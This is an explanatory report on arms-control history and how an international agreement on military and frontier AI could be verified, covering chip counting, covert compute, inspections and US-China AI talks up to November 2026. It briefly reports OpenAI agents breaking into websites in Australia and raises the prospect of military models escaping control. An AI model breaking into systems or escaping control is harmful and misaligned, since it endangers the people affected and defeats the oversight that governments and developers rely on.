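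The OPCW nevertheless found that Syria had used chemical weapons again, including in three attacks in March 2017. Russia vetoed action in the Security Council. In April 2021 the convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, but this did little to change Assad's behaviour.

Inspectors got much better access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists more than 100 further sites that may have been part of the programme. In May 2026 an inspection team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. UN News' *Syria* reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

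The inspectors had reported gaps in Syria's declaration since 2014, but by May 2026 they had resolved only 7 of 26 outstanding issues. They had no power to enter buildings at will in a country at war, or to punish the government when its answers made no sense.

### Greenhouse gases: an exemption by request

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Governments mostly calculate emissions from the fuel that people and companies burn (a tonne of jet fuel produces a little over three tonnes of carbon dioxide), and foreign experts review the calculations. Military fuel would be easy to include, but the fuel figures can reveal how much an army trains and where it operates.

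The US military asked for an exemption from the Kyoto Protocol on national security grounds, according to Grist's *U.S. military no longer automatically exempt from emissions targets under Paris deal*. Governments agreed on a narrower exemption than people often assume. It left multilateral operations under the UN Charter out of national totals, along with fuel for international flights and shipping. Emissions from domestic bases still counted in principle, but governments could merge them with other categories or withhold the details. The United States never ratified the protocol, so the exemption it had obtained applied only to other countries' armed forces.

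The Paris Agreement of 2015 ended the automatic exemption for military emissions but did not require armed forces to cut them. Each country sets its own targets and decides whether to report military emissions separately. The Obama administration did not expect cuts from its armed forces before 2030. Even so, an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation feared that a later president could use the agreement as a "trojan horse" against the military.

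CEOBS, a British charity that studies the environmental effects of war, wants the UN to make full reporting compulsory. Campaigners, including No to NATO in *COP28's Delinquent Emitter*, put the military share of global emissions at 5.5%. CEOBS and another group produced that figure in 2022 by extrapolating from a few countries' data. Their estimate includes the supply chains that equip armies and has a range of 3.3 to 7%. No better figure is available, partly because of the exemption.

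### How AI compares

The table compares the four cases with frontier AI. The entries are rough judgments.

| Technology | Visible to outsiders? | Military value | States able to make or use it | Civil use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Barely, since ordinary laboratories can make them | Doubtful for a nuclear power | Dozens | Medicine and vaccines |
| Nuclear weapons | Partly: large plants and radioactive traces | Very high | Nine have them; others could build them | Power and medicine |
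| Chemical weapons | Partly, but the plants resemble civil ones | Limited against a prepared army | Dozens; eight declared stocks | A large industry |
| Greenhouse gases | Yes, through fuel records | Armies depend on fuel | All | Nearly the whole economy |
| Frontier AI | Data centres are visible, but their use is not | Possibly very high | The United States and China; a few others are behind | Potentially the whole economy |

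Great powers gave up biological and chemical weapons more readily because they could rely on nuclear ones. The Soviet Union was the exception, and it cheated on the biological weapons ban, which had no provision for inspections. AI's military value is closer to that of nuclear weapons, and the strongest states wrote a nuclear treaty that let them keep their own weapons. START is more encouraging, because both superpowers accepted limits on weapons they valued highly. However, four or five cases are too few to establish a rule, and the same few governments negotiated nearly all of these agreements.

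Biological weapons show how hard it is to control a technology that is easy to copy and conceal. A laboratory can grow a stockpile from a tiny sample, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make more copies. Both technologies also use equipment that has innocent purposes. Training is different, because a frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, whereas Soviet biologists could work with equipment much like a vaccine maker's. Even a large programme can stay hidden, though. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, and its real scale stayed secret for about 15 years.

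Most scholars who draw on history prefer the nuclear comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use it. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, while AI is a general-purpose technology, mostly software, that private companies develop quickly. AI has also had no event like the bombing of Hiroshima to convince governments of the danger. Hatz replies that such differences can make the comparison useful, because we also learn from understanding why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

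The sharpest disagreement is about verification. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expects AI inspectors to face problems similar to those that nuclear inspectors have already handled, including counting dual-use items across a whole country, protecting secrets and dealing with well-funded cheats. Baker thinks this could be manageable if states concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in advance, but doubts that they would currently accept checks as costly as the nuclear ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more sceptical, because nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, whereas AI has no equivalent test that can detect a harmful outcome in advance. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet provide evidence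 that all experts would accept.

These positions are compatible, because Baker wants to count chips while the sceptics question whether anyone can predict what a model will do. A treaty that limits the size of training runs mainly needs chip counts, but one that allows safe military models and bans dangerous ones needs a way to predict how a model will behave.

Even counting chips is harder than accounting for uranium, because chips are not radioactive. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, concede this point although they support controls on computing hardware. They add that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A country that received stolen weights could run the model on as many servers as it had, whereas a stolen bomb would give it only one weapon.

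Another difficulty is telling banned weapons from permitted ones. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a Soviet missile, the SS-20, whose first stage closely resembled that of the permitted SS-25, so American inspectors X-rayed containers leaving the factory. Alan Hickey, in Hatz's summary, concludes that an AI agreement would need similar ways to distinguish permitted from restricted systems. But identical copies of a model can be used to write civil software or plan attacks, and scanning the file could not show how a copy is being used.

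The nuclear comparison is also politically awkward. An AI treaty modelled on the NPT might slow the spread of dangerous models by limiting countries such as France or the United Arab Emirates, but it would leave the United States and China, the two states most able to build such models, free to continue.

Other states would also have to accept the inequality. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, also cited by Hatz, argue that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. China could raise the same objection to an AI agreement that preserved the American lead in compute.

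The Chemical Weapons Convention is the better model for binding armies. It covers public and secret programmes in the same terms, provides for inspections of a large civil industry, and lets states protect unrelated secrets. Its most successful part, the destruction of declared stocks, would be hard to repeat for AI. Inspectors can confirm that a shell has been destroyed, but they cannot confirm that a state has deleted every copy of a model. An AI agreement would therefore have to concentrate on preventing training or controlling the chips needed to run trained models.

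Like the climate agreements, the EU AI Act excludes military activity, which also reduces the information available about it. If armies cause 5.5% of emissions, a climate agreement that omits them can still address about 94.5% of the harm, because each tonne does about the same harm wherever it comes from. With AI, however, a single exempt programme could cause most of the harm if its model escaped control.

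These controls took years to put in place. Negotiators worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade, and the Additional Protocol came six years after the discoveries in Iraq. AI methods improve far faster than nuclear material becomes easier to turn into a bomb. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, after ten years of talks a training run of 10²³ FLOP could produce a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and a treaty that still used today's threshold would not cover it.

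## Could a secret state AI programme be detected?

A government that signed a treaty on military AI would want to know whether the other parties were keeping it. The chips, electricity and skilled staff that a frontier model needs could each reveal a covert programme.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of breach. A state might run a data centre that is undeclared or exceeds an agreed size, or it might carry out a forbidden training run in a known data centre. Satellites can help find a building, but from above a forbidden run looks much like permitted work.

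### Ten methods

Wasil and his co-authors describe ten methods of detection and sort them by whose cooperation each needs. Governments can use five of them, which arms-control specialists call national technical means, without the suspected state's consent. Three require that state to admit inspectors, and two require chipmakers to build new functions into their hardware.

| Method | Needs | What it could observe | What it would miss |
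|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Nobody's consent | Large buildings, cooling equipment and heat | What the chips inside compute |
| Whistleblowers | Nobody's consent | Sites, plans and training runs that insiders know of | Whatever no insider dares to report |
| Energy monitoring | Nobody's consent | A large, steady demand for power | Smaller sites; the purpose of the power |
| Customs data | Nobody's consent | Imports beyond what declared sites need | Chips made at home |
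| Financial intelligence | Nobody's consent | Big payments for AI hardware | What the buyer wants the hardware for |
| Data-centre inspections | Access | The number and type of chips, their logs, signs of tampering | Sites that nobody declared |
| Chip-factory inspections | Access | How many chips a plant can make, and of what kind | Chips from earlier years |
| Developer inspections | Access | Code, training records, what staff say in interviews | Software that changes after the visit |
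| Chip location tracking | New hardware | Where each chip is | Older chips; what a chip is doing |
| Chip-based reporting | New hardware | Chips linked or used in forbidden ways | Older chips |

Detection methods that don't need a state's consent mostly rely on tools that governments already have. The International Atomic Energy Agency routinely uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections. Commercial satellites can show details smaller than a metre, and infrared cameras can detect the heat from a data centre, which turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. But ordinary cloud data centres are also large and hot, so images usually give inspectors a reason to ask questions but seldom show whether a site is part of a secret AI programme.

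Electricity use can in principle be used to estimate how many operations chips have performed. The estimate is rough because newer chips do more work per watt. Wasil and colleagues call the method plausible but unproven, and they expect simple measurements to reveal only large violations.

Whistleblowers can report what a building is used for. To encourage them, Wasil and colleagues suggest rewards, legal protection and secure reporting channels. They also suggest regular interviews with staff, so that employees don't have to come forward on their own. They point to the US securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million. A scientist in a secret military institute would take a much greater risk for such a reward, and might have to leave the country to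 collect it.

Intelligence services can also recruit their own sources. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important, because it will flood other channels with disinformation and may make electronic communication less secure. The article also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their sources.

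Investigators can also miss projects that are not especially secret. TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China* relays a Bloomberg report on plans for data centres with 115,000 Nvidia chips, many of them in the western region of Xinjiang. Bloomberg spoke to people familiar with US investigations into how such chips reach China, and none of them had known of the construction. But they may not have seen everything that US intelligence agencies had.

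Inspections could reveal more. Wasil and colleagues cite New START as a precedent. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, in which each side counted specific pieces of hardware. Inspectors in a data centre could check the chips' serial numbers against a declared list. To find out how the chips had been used, they would probably need chips that log their activity.

Chips could also report forbidden uses automatically. The closest precedent is from 2021, when Nvidia sold graphics cards designed to slow down if they detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model. A treaty would need a safeguard that is harder to disable, and would have to deal with the millions of chips already sold without one.

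No single method is reliable, so Wasil and colleagues recommend using several with different weaknesses. Three independent methods that each had a 40% chance of exposing a programme would together have a 78% chance. In practice the chance would probably be lower, because a state careful enough to escape one method is likely to be careful about the others.

### What 10,000 chips can do

How visible a programme is depends mainly on its size. Suppose a state secretly runs 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a type that went on sale in 2022. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job uses about 40% of that. In a year of 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, the chips perform

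10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Each chip draws 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that. The whole hypothetical site would therefore need about 14 megawatts, enough for about 12,000 American homes. That is 1.5% of the power used by xAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI ranked as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts.

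The table compares this site with what it would take to finish the same training runs in 90 days, with H100s in every case. The GPT-4 figure comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that also includes a hypothetical run of 10²⁸ FLOP. The Grok 4 figure is the Epoch AI estimate used earlier.

| Training run | Compute | Time on 10,000 H100s | H100s needed for 90 days | Power for those chips |
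|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 months | 6,400 | 9 MW |
| California's threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP | 9½ months | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 years | 160,000 | 225 MW |
| The run in *AI 2027* | 10²⁸ FLOP | 79 years | 3.2 million | 4,500 MW |

A state could repeat the best training run of 2023 at a site that needs no more power than a mid-sized factory, and satellites and electricity records would probably not single it out. Repeating one of the largest runs of 2025 in a useful time takes hundreds of megawatts, which is hard to overlook. Newer chips would reduce the power needed, but the largest runs have also kept growing. A programme that tried to keep up with the leading labs would therefore be much easier to detect than one that stayed a few years behind.

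The H100 is less outdated than its age suggests. According to IFP, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of the same generation, and developers train frontier models on each generation for about four years.

The detection methods above all concern training. No satellite, power meter or customs record would reveal a state running or fine-tuning a stolen model on a few servers. Wasil and colleagues leave detecting the forbidden use of finished models to future research.

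### Counting chips at the source

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, propose verification that relies more on tracking chips than on searching for hidden data centres. A search has to cover a whole country, and smaller sites are harder to detect. Chips are made in very few places, so inspectors can count them there and ask where each one went.

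MIRI's researchers think inspectors could follow practically every new AI chip into a declared data centre, because the supply chain depends on so few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and perhaps two or three of its plants can produce most of the AI chips now sold. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips use. The researchers acknowledge that China is building its own supply chain, so Chinese factories would need inspectors too.

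Chips that companies sold before an agreement are harder to find. MIRI's team guesses that chips with the combined computing power of 10,000 to 500,000 H100s would stay hidden. The lower figure is the size of the site in the example. With 500,000, a state could repeat Grok 4's training in a month. The number of hidden chips should fall over the years as they wear out, though nobody has good data on how long that takes.

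Under current export controls, sellers and officials easily lose track of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China, and found direct evidence for nearly 300,000 of them in indictments and investigative reporting. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that traces illicit trade, found more diverted chips in trade data and six months of government records, and says its count is almost certainly too low. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company accused of helping to supply China, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025.

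These leaks are weak evidence of how well a treaty would work, because China has tried to get round the export controls but would have agreed to the treaty. They would still make a treaty harder to verify, because inspectors can't tell that chips are missing unless they know how many there should be. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that two independent estimates came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but that the figure is reliable only to within an order of magnitude. Ten thousand chips are less than half a percent of that total, too few to notice given that uncertainty.

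### How large could a covert programme be?

The most detailed public estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can monitor. *AI 2040* presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a forecast.

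A supplement to the scenario, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips that starts a year before the deal. It estimates that if the United States also carries out its side competently, China could end up with 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which doesn't account for the chance that someone discovers the programme later.

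The scenario's figure of 1.5 million H100-equivalents is 150 times the size of the site in the worked example. It is so high because the scenario projects a world total of about 200 million by the start of 2029, and 1.5 million would be 0.75% of that. At the speeds assumed above, a programme of this size could repeat Grok 4's training in ten days and complete a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in a little over six months. One branch of the scenario has a programme of 500,000, which would need about 19 months for the 10²⁸ FLOP run.

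The AI Futures Project nevertheless expects a covert programme to be slow, because AI research also needs a lot of compute for experiments. The programme with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have about half a percent of the compute that open projects devote to AI research. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, puts the hidden share at 1.5%, just above the top of the range. He says the forecasters think a programme of that size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (AI improving itself ever faster) and gain a decisive advantage.

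If the estimate is right, an agreement could tolerate some cheating for years. But the forecasters admit to "substantial uncertainty", and *Additional research for Plan A* mentions that team members had different intuitions about covert programmes. The estimate also assumes that the US government does its part well.

### Better algorithms

Progress in algorithms is the more serious reason for doubt. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, which is close to some estimates for recent years. Today, the 10,000 hidden chips would need four years to train a model as capable as Grok 4. After two years of such progress, they would need about five months. Inspectors would still be looking for the same 14 megawatts, but the programme would be far more dangerous. Alexander accepts that once a university's computers could train a dangerous model, no agreement could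 rely on verification, because anyone might be hiding a few such computers.

One critic in the discussion of *AI 2040* argues that researchers will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to make limits on data centres useless, and wants governments to restrict the publication of AI research. Another participant replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. But MIRI's researchers cite early evidence that about two thirds of a sample of recent innovations required less computing speed than 16 H100s provide.

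Both could be right if researchers invent methods on a few chips but need many more to test them in a large model. MIRI's proposal relies partly on this need for more chips. Developers would have to show inspectors the code for any training run above 10²² FLOP, and unfamiliar techniques would count as a sign of forbidden research. A covert programme could then test new ideas at scale only on its hidden chips.

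The AI Futures Project favours slowing algorithmic progress and letting compute grow instead, because an algorithm, unlike chips, can spread to a covert programme as soon as someone publishes or steals it. Having each government post officials in the other's labs would help to enforce the slowdown. But another commenter points out that both governments would then learn of any very efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret.

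MIRI's researchers propose monitoring people as well as chips. They believe a few hundred researchers are critical to frontier AI, and that governments could check what those people were working on. Auditors could also work permanently at companies that used to do frontier AI research, as two government inspectors do at every American nuclear power plant. These checks would stop working well if AI systems took over most of the research, which is one reason MIRI's team wants an agreement soon.

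### Inspecting data centres that everyone knows about

Even a perfect count of chips would not show what their owners do with them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues examined this problem under deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training over many small data centres, that algorithms improve fast, that armies and intelligence services use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to regulate even that work in detail. They then asked which agreements states could verify now, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

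| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years' work? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same limit |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

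Existing hardware is enough for the agreements in the first two rows, which resemble earlier deals on technologies such as civil nuclear energy. A limit on training runs belongs in the fourth row. States can learn something about each other's data centres and power stations from outside, but Harack and colleagues think they are unlikely to learn what the chips compute that way. The inspected state has to help prove that it is complying, and the equipment for this is not yet in place.

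Weapons that carry their own AI, such as drones, are the hardest to inspect, for technical and political reasons. An army may have hundreds of thousands of drones, and its technicians can change their software the day after an inspection. An inspector who examined a drone closely enough to check whether it complied with a rule about targeting might also learn how to defeat the drone. Frontier training is easier to inspect because, for now, it takes place in data centres, which stay in one place, so inspectors can seal the equipment and come back.

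### Checking a computation without seeing it

A government will not let a rival read its training data or copy its models, so engineers have proposed checks that would reveal whether a computation broke a rule and as little else as possible.

The simplest check, which MIRI's researchers mention, is to switch the chips off and verify that no power reaches them. This works with existing technology and exposes no secrets, but it makes the chips useless. At the other extreme, future chips could classify their own work and report only forbidden kinds. Nobody has built a secure version, and the researchers expect that to take years.

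Yonadav Shavit, whom Wasil and colleagues cite, proposed something in between in 2023. During training, the chips would occasionally record a hash of the model's weights. A hash is a short code calculated from data. It changes completely if the data change at all, and nobody can recover the data from it. The developer would keep a full record of the training run. Inspectors could then expose a false record by repeating a small part of the run and checking whether the resulting weights had the recorded hash.

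*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every wire between an AI data centre and the outside world to calculate hashes of all the data passing through. An auditor could later pick any stretch of traffic and demand the original data. The operator would send the data to a secure facility, which would confirm that it matched the hash, check it against the rules and keep the contents private.

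The operator would not know in advance which stretches the auditor would pick. If 1% of them contained evidence of a breach, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. A separate gateway device would remove hidden signals that hashes cannot catch. The design is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. It would not stop the work itself, and it covers only the wires of a data centre that inspectors already know about.

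Someone also has to run the secure facility. Harack and colleagues suggest a data centre that both sides have verified, down to its hardware and code. It would perform the checks without revealing the data to either side. They believe it could be working within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Alexander reports a similar estimate of one to two years for the monitoring technology in Plan A.

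### Classified sites

States have good reasons to keep foreigners out of some data centres even when they are not cheating. The US supercomputer El Capitan could train a large model, but it also simulates nuclear weapons, so the US government would be unlikely to let Chinese inspectors study its programs. Intelligence services would also refuse inspections, because they use their computers to break codes and store the names of informants.

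Honest states may also refuse inspections to protect their secrets, so a refusal is weak evidence of cheating. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a state is cheating, that a cheating state would always refuse an inspection, and that an honest state would refuse 80% of the time. After a refusal, the probability of cheating rises only from 10% to about 12%. If honest states refused only 10% of the time, it would rise to about 53%. Checks that protect secrets therefore also make a refusal stronger evidence of cheating, because honest states have less reason to refuse them.

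A state may also be secretive to hide weakness. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a possible Chinese strategy for catching up that includes concealing both strengths and weaknesses, which would make China harder for the United States to predict. A state doing this might guard an empty data centre as closely as one running a forbidden programme.

Whatever a state reveals to prove its compliance may also make it less secure, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. They advise governments to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors can visit one without entering the other. Where that is impossible, inspectors could count the chips entering a site to work out an upper limit on what it could train. If they knew that 10,000 H100s had entered a closed military base, they could rule out a training run on the scale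 of Grok 4 within a year, but not one on the scale of GPT-4.

Monitoring devices could in principle narrow this gap, if security officials were willing to install them. Intelligence services know that such equipment can be used to spy on its owner. For decades the CIA and its West German counterpart secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to more than 100 governments. Rival states are unlikely to trust devices built by each other, so they would probably have to design them together, and each would need to take samples apart before installing one in a classified building.

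## What have governments agreed with one another about AI so far?

Governments have negotiated only one treaty specifically about AI, the Council of Europe's convention, and it excludes national defence. Their other agreements on AI are declarations, UN resolutions and understandings between leaders, which no court can enforce. Several of these do cover armed forces, unlike most civil AI laws.

### Declarations on military AI

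In February 2023 the United States proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and published a revised version that November. States that endorse it promise to check that their military AI complies with international law, test it throughout its working life, train the people who use it, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The revised version left out the February text's call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

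The promises in the declaration concern how carefully armed forces develop and use AI. They do not forbid any particular system, so an army could train a model of any size and still keep them. The declaration also does not provide for inspections.

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. About as many endorsed a longer "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles, and the United States and China declined.

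The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. This dilemma explains reluctance to accept strict limits better than it explains the refusals in A Coruña. The principles there included human responsibility for AI weapons and clear chains of command, which would have restricted the United States very little. Some delegates blamed the refusals on strained relations between the United States and its European allies.

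### The United Nations

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote. The United States led one, on safe and trustworthy systems, and China led the other, on helping poorer countries to build and use AI. Both exclude military AI. So does the mandate of the scientific panel and governance dialogue that the Assembly created in 2025.

The general AI summits have also produced nothing that binds armies. The United States and China signed the first declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. It warned that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. The United States refused to sign the next major one, in Paris in February 2025, but both countries endorsed another in New Delhi a year later.

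The UN General Assembly passed a separate resolution on military AI in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked governments for their views, but set no limits.

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for longer, since 2014, in Geneva. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 the treaty's members agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them, including Russia, India and the United States, can block a ban. The group's current mandate, which runs to the end of 2026, is to draft parts of a possible agreement, and it leaves open whether the agreement should be binding.

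These talks could in principle limit what armies build, but much depends on how an autonomous weapon is defined. In 2022 China proposed banning only those with several features at once, including that nobody can stop them after launch. Few commanders would want such a weapon even without a ban. Most countries favour a stronger agreement, and in November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly backed further work on one by 156 votes to 5. The United States and Russia voted against it, though the United States had supported similar resolutions in 2023 and 2024.

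### Biden, Xi and nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for caution in developing military AI. Both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting, though the leaders signed no treaty.

The United States had already made this commitment on its own in 2022. The statement mattered mainly because China, which had avoided such a promise, joined in. It covers only one decision, so AI could still analyse the radar data that convinces a president that missiles are coming. Neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command system to check whether it keeps the promise.

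### The September 2026 summit

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but no regular talks followed. Discussions resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations in New York. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led them, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Neither man is responsible for an army or an intelligence service. At the talks, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Stan reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

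Trump did not want to go much further. Before he met Xi in Washington on 24 September, he wrote of SI that “I want to leave it exactly where it is” and claimed that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi called for keeping AI under human control during the visit (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next session due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Each published its own account. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and claimed that both leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese foreign ministry called them the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The difference in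 names changes little, since the US government uses SI for AI in general. Neither account defines an incident, and it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Several specialists suggested definitions to the US government broadcaster VOA. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done in Australia. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and wanted both leaders to be told quickly about anything that affected nuclear command systems.

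A warning could matter because the victim of such an accident would see only the attack. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would have to decide whether Washington had sent it. A call explaining that a test had gone wrong might prevent retaliation, if Beijing believed it.

Triolo also points out that each government would first need a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires such reports, but they go to a state office. Such laws would not cover an agent that escaped from an army's laboratory. The army would have to decide to tell its government's representatives in the channel, and might prefer to keep the programme secret.

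Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, proposed an agenda for the November dialogue between China and the US on AI. The two sides would agree on what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail. The commentary also called for consequences if a side failed to report.

### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

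On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue would help prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for “keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology”, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Testing before release is the item on this agenda closest to a rule on development. But a government can learn how its rival tests models without promising to test its own, let alone military models it never releases.

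HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

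VOA reports that neither government put this agreement in a written statement. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for cooperation on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the account does not mention military decisions. The same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought, but its text, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), does not mention AI. Bessent's account is therefore the main evidence that the understanding exists, and no public Chinese statement shows whether Beijing would describe it the same way.

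His two sentences also differ in scope. If humans must take part in any military decision that involves AI, an army could not let a drone choose its own target, but if the rule covers only major actions, a general could order an attack and leave the drones to select hundreds of targets. The word "involved" is also vague, since it covers an officer who approves a computer's list in ten seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay human, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He thinks the Chinese army wants AI partly to decide faster than its enemies, an advantage that careful human review would reduce.

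After returning to Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". Eight weeks earlier, he had wanted to leave everything as it was. He gave no details of the guardrails and no date for negotiating them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The Shenzhen meeting was not a session of the AI dialogue. Officials scheduled one for 27 November and prepared it as part of the trade talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet UDN. It is unclear whether they met that day or agreed on anything.

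| Agreement | Written? | Binding? | Covers armies? | What it limits | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles on autonomous weapons (2019) | Yes | No | Yes | Mainly use | No |
| US-led political declaration (2023) | Yes | No | Yes | How armies develop and use AI, not what they build | No |
| REAIM documents (2023–2026) | Yes | No | Yes | Mainly use | No |
| UN resolutions on civil AI (2024) | Yes | No | No | Nothing specific | No |
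| UN resolution on military AI (2024) | Yes | No | Yes | Nothing new | No |
| Biden and Xi (2024) | Yes, in separate accounts | No | Yes | Use, for nuclear weapons only | Hardly |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Yes, in separate accounts | No | Unclear | Nothing | Only if a hidden incident comes to light |
| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen (November 2026) | No | No | Yes, by Bessent's account | Use | No |

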